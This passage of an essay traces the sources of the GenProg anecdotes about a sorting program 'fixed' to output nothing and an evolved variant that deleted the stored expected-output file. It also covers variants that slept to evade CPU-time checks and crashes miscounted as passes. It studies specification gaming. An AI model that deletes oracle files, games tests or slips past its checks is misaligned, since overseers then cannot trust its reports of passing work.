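# The GenProg Sorting and Deleted-File Stories: Their Sources and How Accurately They Were Retold

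## How GenProg searches for a repair and decides that it has one

GenProg is a research program that repairs bugs in other programs by simulated evolution. Writing on artificial intelligence often repeats two stories about it. In the first, GenProg "repaired" a faulty sorting program by making it always return nothing, and the result passed its tests. In the second, an evolved program passed its tests by deleting the file that held the expected output. Both stories appear in the slides for Weimer's conference talk *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (2013) and in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes about simulated evolution by Lehman, Clune and colleagues. Lists, research papers, a popular book and the press have since repeated them. Tracing where the stories come from, and how much of them the people who took part in the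 work recorded, takes some knowledge of how GenProg works, particularly what it accepts as a repair.

GenProg belongs to automated program repair, a field that builds software to fix bugs in other programs. Four people wrote the 2009 paper that introduced it. Westley Weimer, then at the University of Virginia, and Stephanie Forrest, then at the University of New Mexico, later wrote the final report to the US Air Force, which paid for part of the work. Claire Le Goues, Weimer's doctoral student, was first author of a long journal paper on the algorithm. ThanhVu Nguyen, at New Mexico, worked on the original system and then on ways to infer a program's intended rules from its runs. Eric Schulte, also of New Mexico, wrote a 2010 paper with Forrest and Weimer that extended the method from C source code to assembly code, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces. Weimer's slides place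 the deleted-file story in that branch of the work.

By 2012 GenProg had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in eight C programs, at a computing cost of about $7 per repair. In *It Does What You Say, Not What You Mean*, Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) looked back on the project at the conference where it had first appeared. The conference had named their original paper the most influential of its 2009 meeting.

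### From a faulty program to a population of variants

GenProg starts from a program with a known bug and a set of tests. The positive tests, which the program already passes, represent everything it must keep doing. The negative tests are those it fails because of the bug. These tests are GenProg's only description of what the program should do. In *GenProg*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) present this as an advantage because the method works on old software without formal specifications, annotations or special coding practices.

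Weimer's lecture slides, *Automated Program Repair*, contain an example small enough to follow by hand. A function prints the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b, by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger until b reaches zero. If a starts at zero, the function correctly prints b but then mistakenly enters the subtraction loop, where it subtracts zero from b forever. A positive test might supply 12 and 18 and expect 6. A negative test might supply 0 and 55 and expect 55 within some time limit.

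GenProg searches for a repair by making altered copies of the program, called variants. In C code, it changes only whole statements and never rewrites the expressions inside them. It copies any code it inserts from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that a program that makes a mistake in one place probably handles the same thing correctly in another.

Early versions of GenProg could delete a statement, insert a copy of another one after it, or swap two statements. Swapping was up to ten times less successful than the other two. By 2012, when Weimer and Forrest reported to the Air Force in the University of Virginia's *Generic and Automated Runtime Program Repair*, they had dropped it in favour of replacement, which deletes a statement and puts a copy of another in its place. GenProg chooses deletion, insertion or replacement at random, with equal odds.

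GenProg's choice of where to edit is less random. It records which statements run during each test, and a statement that runs only in a negative test is ten times as likely to be changed as one that runs in both negative and positive tests. In the divisor function, the line that prints b runs only when a is zero, so GenProg is especially likely to edit there. The repair on the lecture slides only inserts a copy of the function's final "return" right after that line.

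GenProg searches for a repair by breeding edited variants of the program. In the main experiments in the University of Virginia report, each run began with 40 randomly edited variants. GenProg compiled them, ran them on tests and gave each a score. It then chose parents by tournament, drawing small groups at random and keeping the best scorer from each. It combined the edits of paired parents to make offspring, edited parents and offspring again, and repeated the process. As Lehman and colleagues explain, a program that passes more tests is likely to have more offspring. The run ended when a variant passed every test, or after ten generations or twelve hours if none did. GenProg ran ten of these searches in parallel for each bug, each from a different random starting point, and all ten failed for 50 of the 105 bugs.

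### The score

The rule that scores each variant is the fitness function, and GenProg's is a weighted count of the tests a variant passes. In the Air Force report a negative test counts for twice as much as a positive one:

score = (positive tests passed) + 2 × (negative tests passed)

If a program has five positive tests and one negative test, the faulty original passes the five and fails the one, so it scores 5 + 2 × 0 = 5. A full repair scores 5 + 2 × 1 = 7, the maximum. A variant that passes the negative test but fails one positive test scores 4 + 2 = 6. It scores higher than the original and has a good chance of becoming a parent. A variant that passes the negative test but fails all five positive tests scores 2.

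The group chose the weights by judgement and did not always choose the same ones. Le Goues and colleagues gave a positive test a weight of 1 and a negative test a weight of 10, to put the emphasis on fixing the fault. The two schemes compare as follows for the same six tests.

| Program | Positive tests passed | Negative tests passed | Score if a negative test counts 2 | Score if a negative test counts 10 |
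|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty original | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Bug cured, one function broken | 4 | 1 | 6 | 14 |
| Bug cured, everything else broken | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Full repair | 5 | 1 | 7 | 15 |

With the heavier weight, a wrecked program scores twice as much as the original. Its score is still below 15, so the search would not stop there, but the program would be a strong candidate for breeding. Le Goues and colleagues describe a similar variant of nullhttpd, a small web server that an attacker can crash or take over with a malformed request. The variant avoids crashing by processing no requests at all. The positive tests are there to rule out such variants, but they can only detect the loss of behavior they cover.

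Large programs can have far too many tests to run on every variant. The PHP language interpreter, one of the eight programs in the Air Force study, had 8,471. GenProg therefore chose which variants to breed by running all the negative tests and a random sample of the positive ones. It ran the full set only on the variants that scored best, and reported a variant as a repair only if it passed every test.

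### What counts as a pass

In software testing, the oracle is the part of a test that determines whether an output passes. Weimer's lecture slides, *Automated Program Repair*, split a test into an input, an expected answer and a comparator, which determines whether the actual answer is close enough to the expected one. Good oracles are hard to obtain. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, points out that without an automatic oracle, a person has to judge whether the program behaved correctly. GenProg may try thousands of variants for a single bug, too many for a person to judge, so its oracle has to be software.

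The sorting story involves an oracle that checks a property of the output, and the deleted-file story involves one that compares the output with a reference output file, a stored copy of the right answer. For a sorting program, a property check might test that no number in the output is smaller than the number before it. This needs no stored answer, and it accepts every output that has the property, including outputs its writer did not anticipate. In a comparison, the test might give the program 3, 1, 2 and check the output against a file containing 1, 2, 3. A comparison is much stricter about content, but it depends on the stored file being there and on the test harness, the scripts that run the program, apply the oracle and report the result.

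The web server example uses both kinds, and it shows how much the details of a test can matter. In the simple version, the negative test sends the attack and then checks one property, whether the server is still running. A server that ignores all requests would pass. The positive test fetches the index page and compares it with the expected copy. For the actual experiment, Le Goues and colleagues wrote a stricter negative test, which followed the attack with an ordinary request for the index page and failed the variant unless the correct page came back. The bug and the search were the same, but a server that ignored all requests would fail this test.

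Each test yields a pass or a fail, and GenProg selects variants only by their total number of passes. Any variant that passes every test therefore counts as a repair, regardless of how it passes them. This follows from the group's own definition. Le Goues and colleagues define a repair as a change that makes a program pass a set of tests, and they accept that this makes every such change "acceptable".

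GenProg uses the same tests to clean up a repair after finding it. A successful variant usually contains at least ten times as many edits as it needs, so GenProg removes those that don't affect any test result. A programmer can then read the remaining edits, about five lines on average, and reject them, but this review happens too late to influence the search. Weimer wrote in the 2013 slides, "Currently, we trust the test suppliers".

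The trust can fail through specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as behaviour that meets the letter of an objective without achieving what the person who set it wanted. In one of their examples, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the red block over instead.

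The lecture slides report a check in which three of GenProg's repairs did well, so it would be wrong to conclude that its repairs are mostly of this kind. The repairs were for nullhttpd, another web server called lighttpd, and PHP. The researchers produced each repair with about ten tests, then gave the repaired programs requests that the search had not used: 138,226 for the two web servers and 12,375 for a reservation system written in PHP. They required the same answers as before, bit for bit, in the same time or less. Faulty repairs lost at most 0.03% of the requests. The researchers had picked the programs themselves, and three is a small number, but on this evidence about ten decent tests can be enough to get a real repair.

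The PHP repair also shows that it is not always clear whether a patch is a legitimate repair. The bug was an overflow that an attacker could trigger by having PHP replace a single character throughout a very long string. GenProg's patch disabled single-character replacement, so PHP returned the string unchanged and still passed every test. Le Goues and colleagues defend the patch, arguing that disabling a function is often a legitimate response to a security hole, but they add that it could do harm in other settings.

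## The 2013 conference talk in which both stories appear

Le Goues and colleagues could defend GenProg's PHP patch as a reasonable response to a security hole, but nobody could defend the patches in the sorting and deleted-file stories that way. The earliest record found of either story is an 87-slide deck that Weimer made for a keynote he gave at the Symposium on Search Based Software Engineering, which met in St Petersburg, Russia, from 24 to 26 August 2013. The symposium is for researchers who treat programming problems as searches among many candidate solutions.

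### The two slides

The sorting story takes up four lines on slide 45. Weimer attributes the test to "MIT Lincoln Labs", meaning Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs for the US Department of Defense. The program was "sort", and the tests checked that "the output of sort is in sorted order". GenProg's fix was "always output the empty set". In the last line, Weimer adds in parentheses that more tests yield a better repair.

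The deleted-file story is on slide 46, under "binary / assembly repairs", meaning repairs to compiled or nearly compiled programs. The tests compared your-output.txt, the output of the program under repair, with trusted-output.txt, the correct output. GenProg's fix was "delete trusted-output.txt, output nothing". Weimer sums this up with the programmers' saying "Garbage In, Garbage Out".

Weimer doesn't date either event or show any code from the faulty program or the patch. He doesn't identify the bug that GenProg was supposed to fix. "Sort" might be the standard Unix utility of that name or a short programming exercise. He describes each set of tests in a single phrase, doesn't describe the harness that ran them, and doesn't name anyone who saw the result. Lehman and colleagues published a fuller version five years later.

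The number of runs is also missing, and it matters because GenProg's search is random. If the trick turned up in ten runs out of ten, it was probably the easiest way to pass those tests rather than a one-time oddity.

The words in quotation marks, such as "always output the empty set", must be a person's description of a patch or of a program's behaviour, because GenProg produces edits to statements or instructions. For the sorting story, that person may not have been Weimer. If staff at Lincoln Laboratory ran the test, as his wording suggests, he may well have heard the result from them. He was closer to the assembly work, having written the 2010 paper on it with Schulte and Forrest.

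Weimer cites no papers or Lincoln Laboratory reports on slides 42 to 53, where he describes what went wrong with GenProg, although he cites papers constantly elsewhere in the deck, sometimes several on one slide. The evidence for both stories at this point is therefore the word of one of GenProg's creators. He was in a good position to know what happened and had little reason to invent failures of his own tool. But he was also telling the stories to amuse an audience, in a part of the talk that his outline labels "the fun part", and people who tell a story for laughs tend to leave out the untidy details.

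### The other lessons from GenProg

Weimer called this part of the talk the field's "seamy underbelly". He began by comparing automated repair to a whiny child who gets into the bathtub as told and then objects that nobody mentioned washing. His first example was nullhttpd, the small web server for which Le Goues and colleagues wrote a stricter attack test. The group had given GenProg five tests of ordinary behaviour, including a GET request, which asks the server for a page. The bug was in how the server handled POST requests, which browsers use to send data such as a completed form. GenProg removed the POST function. When the group added a sixth test, GenProg produced a high-quality repair.

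This account is only a little longer than the one on the sorting slide, but it is much easier to check because it names a real program and a particular function, and describes the results before and after more tests were added. The sorting slide also ends with a line about more tests, but doesn't give a number. Weimer may have been reporting a second experiment in which GenProg repaired the sorting program properly, or he may just have been repeating the lesson of the nullhttpd case.

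The next example, PHP, is closer to the deleted-file story because the weakness was in the code that ran the tests. GenProg ran PHP's own test harness through a wrapper, a small program that passed the results along. When a program ends on a Unix system, its parent program receives a single number that combines the exit code with the signal that killed the program, if one did. The parent separates the two by shifting and masking bits. Weimer reports that PHP's harness and GenProg's wrapper handled the shifting differently, so variants that always crashed with a segmentation fault, an illegal access to memory, counted as passing.

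Weimer didn't give the exact mistake, but it would be enough for the wrapper to read only the bits for the exit code. Those bits are zero after such a crash, and zero usually means success. He asked the audience to imagine this happening at a company and to consider whose "fault" or "responsibility" it would be.

The sleeping programs appear a little later, among the reasons for running variants in a sandbox, an environment that limits the damage a program can do. The group measured each variant's processor time to catch infinite loops. A sleeping program uses almost none, so a variant that slept forever escaped the check. Weimer writes, naturally enough, that these programs slept "to avoid" it, but GenProg's search makes random edits with no such purpose, and some of the results happen to get past the check.

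The sleeping programs may also be weaker evidence than the other cases. Weimer uses the phrase "GenProg's fix" for nullhttpd, the sorting program, the deleted file and PHP, which implies that the variant passed every test in each case. He writes only that GenProg "has created" programs that sleep forever. They got past the limit on processor time, but he doesn't say that any of them became a repair.

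The same goes for the rest of that slide. Some variants killed the shell that had started them. Others requested memory in an endless loop until Linux, which shuts down programs when memory runs out, sometimes shut down GenProg. Others emailed the developers so often that Amazon, whose computers the group was renting, warned the group that it looked like a spammer. The variants gained nothing from this behavior, but it makes the deleted-file story more believable because it shows that variants could affect things outside themselves, including the software that was testing them.

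Weimer also gave examples of bad tests that people had written for large open-source programs. One passed only if the date was before 31 December 2012. Another checked files against modification times that the developer had written into the test. A third generated a random identifier beginning with 999 and then, because of a typing error, checked that it began with 9996. If all ten digits are equally likely to come next, a correct program passes that test about one time in ten.

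The group's first defence was what Weimer calls a sanity check. Before starting a search, GenProg confirmed that the original program compiled, passed all the tests unrelated to the bug and failed all the tests for the bug. This caught many early difficulties in reproducing bugs, but it would not have caught either trick because it examined only the original program. For example, a faulty sorting program that puts numbers in the wrong order fails an order check, so the sanity check would not show that a program printing nothing passes the same order check.

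### What Weimer used the stories for

Weimer opened the keynote with bug bounties, the payments companies offer to strangers who find faults in their software. Only 38% of the submissions to one company identified a real bug, but the company still considered the money well spent. His "modest proposal" was to have software find and fix the bugs, either instead of strangers or alongside them. He surveyed about twenty repair systems, discussed GenProg's mistakes, and ended with three challenges for the audience: better tests and oracles, shared benchmarks, and more studies with human participants.

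The two stories prepared the audience for the first of these challenges. Weimer put the point as a formula:

repair quality = min(technique, test suite)

Here "min" means the smaller of the two. If the tests are poor, the repairs will be poor however good the search is. In the sorting story, a faster search would only have found the empty output sooner. Blaming the tests is convenient for somebody who builds repair tools, but it fits the sorting story well, because a program that prints nothing passes a test that checks only the order of the output.

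Weimer argued that researchers had put their effort into the wrong half of testing. They had many tools for generating inputs that exercise most of a program, but in his telling those tools could detect a failure only if the program crashed. Researchers lacked a way to generate oracles. Since oracles that check every aspect of correct behaviour were too much to ask for, he proposed partial ones as an intermediate step.

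Researchers can get partial oracles by watching a program run and collecting statements that are true every time, such as "the output is as long as the input". They then make small deliberate changes to the program and keep only the statements that some changed version violates, since a statement that no faulty version violates is useless for finding faults. Weimer called this a "great combination". His own sorting story illustrates why the second step is essential. "The output is in sorted order" is already a partial oracle, and a program that printed nothing satisfied it. That program would have failed a check on the length of the output.

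Weimer offers a simpler remedy on slide 69, in the part of the talk about benchmarks. He recommends asking, for any test meant for automated repair, whether an empty program, an infinite loop, or a program that always crashes with a segmentation fault could pass it. He gives two examples of inadequate tests. One passes any program that finishes within ten seconds, including an empty program and one that crashes at once. The other passes any program whose output doesn't contain a certain bad string, including a program that prints nothing.

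The first question would have exposed the weakness in the sorting test, provided that the test treated an empty output as sorted, but not the weakness in the deleted-file story. An empty program prints nothing and leaves trusted-output.txt in place, so the comparison fails and the test looks sound. The weakness appears only when the program under test can also change the file that the test relies on. Slide 69 has no question about this, although Weimer had described such a case twenty-three slides earlier.

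### The printed abstract

The symposium's proceedings contain a three-page abstract by Weimer with the same title as the talk. It has one page of summary, followed by 24 references. Neither story is in it, though later authors cite it as a source for them. It doesn't mention Lincoln Laboratory, a sorting program, a deleted file, or the nullhttpd and PHP cases.

The nearest thing is one sentence in which Weimer promises, "time permitting", a "frank discussion of mistakes made and lessons learned with GenProg". He cites the group's 2012 study of 105 bugs right after the name GenProg. This placement suggests that he cited the paper to identify the tool, so the paper may not describe the mistakes.

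The abstract confirms that Weimer planned to talk about GenProg's mistakes, and the slides show which ones. The phrase "time permitting" leaves some doubt about whether he covered them all in St Petersburg. They come in the middle of the deck, before the three challenges, so he would have had to skip them on purpose rather than run out of time at the end. The slides are still the source for the stories, and a citation to pages 1 to 3 of the proceedings leads to a text that doesn't contain the stories.

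### Weimer's later lectures

Weimer later moved to the University of Michigan, where he used both stories in his teaching. Several versions of the lecture survive, including one on another instructor's course page at Michigan and an undated adaptation at Vanderbilt University. The wording changes a little from one to the next:

| Slides | What Lincoln Labs carried out | What the sorting program output | Name of the deleted file | Label on the deleted-file story |
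|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weimer, 2013 keynote | "test" | "empty set" | trusted-output.txt | "binary / assembly repairs" |
| *Automated Program Repair*, 2018 | "evaluation" | "empty set" | trusted.txt | "Another GenProg example" |
| *Automated Program Repair*, 2021 | "test" | "empty set" | trusted-output.txt | "binary / assembly repairs" |
| *Automated Program Repair*, autumn 2022 | "evaluation" | "empty set" | trusted.txt | "Another GenProg example" |
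| *Automated Program Repair*, winter 2023, another instructor's page | "evaluation" | "empty list" | trusted.txt | "Another GenProg example" |
| *Automated Program Repair*, Vanderbilt, undated | "evaluation" | "empty set" | trusted.txt | "Another GenProg example" |

"MIT Lincoln Labs test of GenProg" could mean that the laboratory merely supplied a test. The 2018 version of *Automated Program Repair* uses the word "evaluation", which makes it more likely that people there were trying GenProg out for themselves, in which case they had the result before Weimer did.

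Because the label "binary / assembly" is missing, a student would assume that the deleted-file story was about the ordinary GenProg for C programs. The 2018 slide credits the 2013 keynote, but only by its title, which is also the title of the printed abstract.

The explanation of another case changed more seriously. In the 2013 version, PHP variants that always crashed had passed because two pieces of software read a status number differently. *Automated Program Repair*, from 2018, has only the line "Always segfault to avoid bad output checks", which describes a different trick, where a program crashes before it can print anything wrong. Weimer may have been thinking of a different case, or he may have shortened the old one until its explanation changed. This is a reason not to read too much into the exact wording of the sorting and deleted-file stories, since none of these slides has a longer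 version to compare them with.

The moral became broader over the same years. The 2018 lecture presents the deleted file as a "canonical perverse incentives situation", in which the repair tool optimises the metric and delivers "what you said", not "what you meant". A version of that phrase became the title of the 2019 retrospective by Weimer and colleagues. According to the lecture, human-written tests are easy to satisfy in unintended ways because the people who write them assume that the developer is a reasonable human being, and rarely test for "creative" or adversarial solutions unless they are outsourcing the work.

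In 2021, Weimer returned to the keynote for a graduate class and repeated its lessons almost word for word. This version of *Automated Program Repair* omits the three questions from slide 69, and the lesson in its conclusion changed from "integrating with existing tests is hard" to "saying what you mean" is hard. He also added a section on the quality of repairs, in which he warned that there are usually infinitely many ways to pass a test and urged researchers to report how good their repairs are as well as how many they have.

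The autumn 2022 version of *Automated Program Repair* adds a reference to design by contract, a method in which programmers write down what must be true before and after each piece of code runs. After a sorting program runs, its output would have to be in order and contain exactly the items in the input. A program that outputs nothing fails the second requirement unless the input was empty.

The version of *Automated Program Repair* on the other instructor's page has "empty list" where Weimer had "empty set", which is arguably an improvement because a sorting program's output is ordered, unlike a set. The Vanderbilt adaptation keeps Weimer's wording for both stories but misstates a result elsewhere in the lecture. Weimer's slide gives 11 days as the average time human developers took to fix each of six bugs, and the adaptation replaces the developers with "tools".

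None of these versions adds a date, a program or a witness to either story. They all come from the same few lines, so they can't corroborate one another. They show that Weimer was still telling both stories nine years after the keynote and had not withdrawn or qualified either.

Weimer didn't always use the two stories when he had the chance. Neither appears in *From Deep Learning to Human Judgments* (Weimer, 2022), his keynote at a workshop on improving software by simulated evolution. In that talk, he warned that researchers were judging machine-written code with scores that ignore what the code does. His example was a score that counts how many words a machine's sentence shares with a human's. By that count, "Mat the cat is on a there" perfectly matches "There is a cat on the mat".

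## The 2018 collection written with the researchers involved

Weimer's slides needed only a few lines for each story because he could explain them aloud. Longer written versions of both stories appeared in the 2018 collection by Lehman and colleagues. Its 53 authors include Weimer and his partners in the work on assembly code, Stephanie Forrest and Eric Schulte, so all three could correct mistakes and add details. The sorting story stayed almost the same, but the deleted-file story changed so much that the two versions could be mistaken for accounts of different events.

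### How the lead authors gathered the stories

For years, researchers in digital evolution (the collection's term for simulated evolution) had told each other about experiments that went wrong in interesting ways. Lehman and colleagues write that researchers sometimes told these stories "as comic relief during talks", and that word-of-mouth accounts are prone to error. Weimer's keynote, with its "fun part", was a talk of this kind.

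Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic, the three lead authors, sent a call for anecdotes to the field's mailing lists. They received about 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which draw on the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone who co-wrote a chosen submission became a co-author of the whole paper. The lead authors borrowed this arrangement from Tim Taylor, who had tried it on a review of artificial life on the web.

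The great strength of this arrangement is that the people who tell the stories put their names to them, but it also favours good stories. The lead authors wanted what they call a "greatest hits" collection, and a submission with a dull or muddled ending was presumably less likely to get in. Even without making anything up, a contributor who half remembers an event has some reason to send in the livelier parts.

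The lack of an earlier paper on either incident doesn't make the stories less credible. In the journal version, published in *Artificial Life* in May 2020, Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers conventionally report the experiments that finally worked as if they had done no others, and that reviewers often penalize those who depart from this convention. According to the page for *Digital Evolution with Joel Lehman, Dusan Misevic, and Jeff Clune*, Software Engineering Daily's interview with the three lead authors, researchers usually throw such results away. If the GenProg group did the same, its members may have had to rely mostly on memory in 2018.

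### What "fact-checked" could mean

In their abstract, Lehman and colleagues call the collection "fact-checked" and its contents "first-hand accounts". Later they say one of their aims was to "collect and validate the true stories from the original scientists". They don't explain how they validated the stories. They describe the call, the selection and the rule on co-authorship, but don't mention asking contributors for code, logs or old emails, or finding a second witness for each event.

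The checking may have consisted of sending the text to the contributors for approval. Three people who knew GenProg well could have objected to a plainly wrong passage, but they would have been much less likely to catch a mistake they all shared, or a detail none of them remembered well enough to dispute.

In the journal version, Lehman and colleagues add one remark on reliability, that experimenters are generally "well situated to objectively report on their subjective experience of surprise". That seems right, but it concerns only how the researchers felt. A person can remember the surprise vividly and still misremember whether a program deleted one file or several.

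Lehman and colleagues cite Weimer's printed abstract for the sorting story, but the abstract doesn't contain it. The same reference appears in the revised version of November 2019 and in the journal version. Evidently, either nobody checked the story against the abstract, or someone did and kept the reference because Weimer had given the talk and was on the author list.

Several other anecdotes in the collection are easier to check than the program-repair passage, which has no video, page number, date or measured result. Peter Krcah bred virtual creatures to jump, and some scored well by somersaulting on a long pole without jumping. That account includes a video link. Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer the composition of rock underground, and the journal version quotes a geologist's scathing verdict from a 1999 paper, with the page number. A Freiburg team's program raised the best score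 in the Atari game *Q\*bert* from around 24,000 to nearly a million by exploiting a bug.

"First-hand" also fits the deleted-file story better than the sorting story. For the deleted file, Lehman and colleagues cite Schulte, Forrest and Weimer's *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (2010), which describes repairing Java byte code and x86 assembly programs. All three also co-wrote the collection. The citation doesn't establish that the 2010 paper contains the story, but it identifies the project the contributors had in mind and matches the label "binary / assembly repairs" on Weimer's slide.

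The sorting test, however, took place at Lincoln Laboratory, and none of the 53 authors lists it as an employer. If Weimer only heard the result from the staff there, the story is second-hand, even though it appears in a collection of first-hand accounts.

### The sorting story gains an explanation

The 2013 slide gave only the property tested and the fix. In the collection, Lehman and colleagues write that Lincoln Laboratory staff evaluated GenProg on a buggy sorting program. The researchers wrote tests to check whether the output numbers were in order, and GenProg "short-circuited" the program so that it always returned an empty list. Lehman and colleagues explain that this passed because the tests scored an empty list "as not being out of order".

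The explanation is the most useful addition, but any programmer could have worked it out from the slide without knowing more about the event. The description of the bug could also have been written without knowledge of the event. Lehman and colleagues write that the program "sometimes failed to correctly sort", as one would expect of any sorting program given to GenProg for repair.

The collection goes slightly beyond the slide in two details. In its account, researchers created the tests, which would mean that GenProg wasn't running on a test suite that came with the program, and the program sorted numbers. The second detail is slightly surprising if "sort" on the slide meant the standard Unix utility, which sorts lines of text by default. It suggests a small exercise program, though most people would also use the word "numbers" to describe sorting to a general reader.

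The change from "empty set" to "empty list" is small, but it could matter to anyone trying to reconstruct the experiment. The slide has the program *output* nothing, which suggests a program that prints its results, while in the collection it *returns* an empty list, as a function inside a larger program would. The trick is the same in both versions, but the collection gives no code to help choose between them.

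Some of this wording probably came from Weimer. He also calls the exercise an "evaluation" in his 2018 lecture slides, where he makes the same point about human-written tests that Lehman and colleagues use to introduce the story. The collection therefore confirms that Weimer still stood by the sorting story five years after the keynote, but it adds hardly any independent evidence that the event happened as he described it.

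### The deleted-file story changes shape

The differences here are too many to put down to a choice of words.

| Detail | Weimer, 2013 slide | Lehman and colleagues, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| System | GenProg, "binary / assembly repairs" | "Other experiments", with a reference to the 2010 assembly paper |
| Expected output | One file, trusted-output.txt | Several text files |
| Scoring | The tests compare two files | The fitness function rewards a small difference from the target |
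| What the variant did | Deleted the file and output nothing | Deleted all the target files |
| Who benefited | The variant itself | The variant and "all of its peers" |
| How the researchers noticed | No explanation | Many perfect scores appeared at once, and someone inspected the programs |

Some of these differences are smaller than they first appear. The one file on Weimer's slide is consistent with several files in the experiment. A test suite normally has several tests, and if each compares an output with a stored answer, there will be several stored answers. Weimer may have written "trusted-output.txt" to show the kind of file involved. He changed it to "trusted.txt" in his 2018 lecture, so he doesn't seem to have treated the name as a factual detail.

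Lehman and colleagues name GenProg at the start of the passage and again for the sorting program and a third incident, but they place the deleted file only "in other experiments". This may be because Schulte's assembly-level system grew out of GenProg, and a careful contributor hesitated to call it by the same name. Weimer did use the name on his slide. Readers of the collection will almost certainly assume that GenProg was responsible, and Weimer's slide supports that for the family of tools, though not necessarily for the exact program.

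The descriptions of scoring are harder to reconcile. Earlier in the passage, Lehman and colleagues define GenProg's fitness as the number of tests a program passes. In the deleted-file story, the fitness function rewards "minimizing the difference" between the program's output and the target, which sounds like a graded score, where a nearly correct answer scores higher than a very wrong one. The assembly experiments may have used such a score, or somebody may have been loosely describing pass-or-fail comparisons, since a program that matches more of the stored answers is, in a sense, closer to the target.

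According to Lehman and colleagues, "many" perfect solutions appeared "suddenly and strangely" after several generations. The researchers examined the programs and found that they were still broken. One variant had deleted the target files when it ran, and with the files gone, the test function gave every program a perfect score.

This makes technical sense up to a point. A deleted file stays deleted unless something restores it, so a single deletion would affect every variant tested afterwards. But "all of its peers" can't be quite right if the search tested variants one at a time. In a population of 40, the usual size in GenProg's main experiments, a deletion by the tenth variant would come too late to help the first nine. GenProg also normally stops once a variant passes every test, so for the researchers to see many variants pass, the search must have finished scoring that generation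 first, or they must have set it to continue.

The collection also omits the detail that the program printed nothing. On the slide, the fix has two parts, deleting the file and outputting nothing, and the second part seems to matter. In the collection, the variant's peers also get full marks, though they were presumably printing various wrong answers. The two versions therefore imply that the comparison behaves differently when the expected output is missing, which is the nearest they come to a real conflict.

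### Fuller memory or a better story?

The simplest explanation for the new details is that participants in the work supplied them. Weimer's slide contained only a set of tests, a fix and a joke. It left out how anyone discovered the deletion, a detail that only a participant would know. A sudden run of perfect scores is also a natural first sign that a shared file has gone missing. Schulte is the most obvious source because he was first author of the assembly paper, though Lehman and colleagues don't record who wrote which part.

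Weimer is a less likely source. He taught the deleted-file story in 2018, the year the collection appeared, and was still teaching it in 2022, both times with one file and no crowd. He may have known the longer version and left it out because a lecture slide has as little room as a keynote slide. Still, he had at least two chances to include the most striking part of the story and didn't.

The other possibility is that the story became neater over the years. By 2018 the assembly paper was eight years old, and Weimer's account of another failure, the crashing PHP variants, no longer included its original explanation. The deleted-file passage is also structured like a detective story, with an unexplained success, a suspicious researcher, an inspection and a culprit. Other anecdotes in the collection have the same structure. In one, Robert Feldt was evolving a system to brake aircraft on a carrier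 and got nearly perfect results almost at once. He became suspicious and found that very large forces were overflowing the simulator's arithmetic and registering as zero.

True accounts will tend to resemble each other in this way, because researchers do find such faults by noticing results that are too good. But the lead authors may also have edited the submissions into a common style, in which case the phrase "suddenly and strangely" is evidence of their editing rather than of what anyone remembered.

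The same passage contains a smaller factual change, which may have come from editing or from memory. In 2013, Weimer, who is also a coauthor of the 2018 paper, didn't claim that any of the programs that slept forever became a repair. Lehman and colleagues place these programs in "another project", in which the fitness function limited processor time, and write that GenProg produced them "in response". This account appears next to two stories about programs with perfect scores, so a reader would naturally assume that the sleeping programs had perfect scores too.

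The details about the many perfect scores and the manual inspection probably come from someone who was there. They are specific, they fit how a shared file behaves, and all three researchers on the assembly work signed the account. The graded score and "all of its peers" look more like imprecise writing. But this is a judgement about plausibility, and a single dated log or email would outweigh it. Both versions agree that an evolved program removed the stored answers and that a broken program got full marks as a result. Anyone who repeats the rest should attribute it to the collection, because the slide doesn't support it.

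### The happy ending

Lehman and colleagues end the passage on the three incidents by writing that "in all cases" changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour "eventually" led to debugged, improved programs.

If this is accurate, the stories become accounts of a mistake that the researchers found and corrected, after which the tool worked. Weimer's line about more tests giving a better repair is then also more likely to refer to an actual second attempt at the sorting program. For the deleted file, the slide has nothing about what happened next, so the collection is the only evidence that the search ever produced a working repair.

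The evidence is thin because a single sentence covers three separate incidents and gives no reference or details about which tests the researchers added, what they forbade, or how many attempts "eventually" took. Closing a loophole rules out a false repair but doesn't guarantee a true one, and GenProg's searches often failed. All three could have succeeded, especially on small programs, but people also use phrases like "in all cases" loosely when ending a paragraph.

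### From the first version to the journal

The program-repair passage hardly changed between 2018 and 2020. "MIT Lincoln Labs" became "MIT Lincoln Lab", and some punctuation and a few connecting words changed. The references have new numbers but are still to the 2013 abstract for the sorting and sleeping programs and the 2010 assembly paper for the deleted file.

The rest of the paper changed more. Lehman and colleagues changed the number of submissions from "over 90" to 90, added the sentence explaining who became a co-author, and renamed the category containing the GenProg stories from "selection gone wild" to "misspecified fitness functions". They also toned down some of the jokes. In the 2018 version, they wrote that Charles Ofria "won the fight against these clever organisms", digital creatures that stopped reproducing whenever they were in his test environment. In the journal version,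 they wrote only that he found "a successful fix".

The deleted-file story kept its "rogue candidate", its exclamation mark and its "creative mischief". The authors revised neighbouring anecdotes with some care, so either they were happy with this one or nobody looked at it closely. The journal updated Forrest's affiliation to Arizona State University and Schulte's to the software company GrammaTech, but still placed Weimer at the University of Virginia, although he had moved to Michigan. He may have preferred to list the university where he did the work, but the old affiliation is a reason not to assume that he reread the passage closely before publication.

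## What the technical papers and reports of the time record

The 2018 collection cites an abstract for the sorting story and a paper for the deleted-file story, but neither contains the story it is cited for. Another paper by the same researchers, published five months before Weimer's keynote, does report deleted test files.

### The paper cited for the deleted file

In September 2010, Schulte and colleagues presented a four-page paper on repairing assembly code at a conference in Antwerp. It does not mention deleted files or a sudden run of perfect scores.

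Their system treated a program as a list of instructions. It copied, deleted, swapped and recombined whole instructions, much as early GenProg did with C statements. It ignored what the instructions did, so it treated one involved in handling a file the same way as one that added two numbers.

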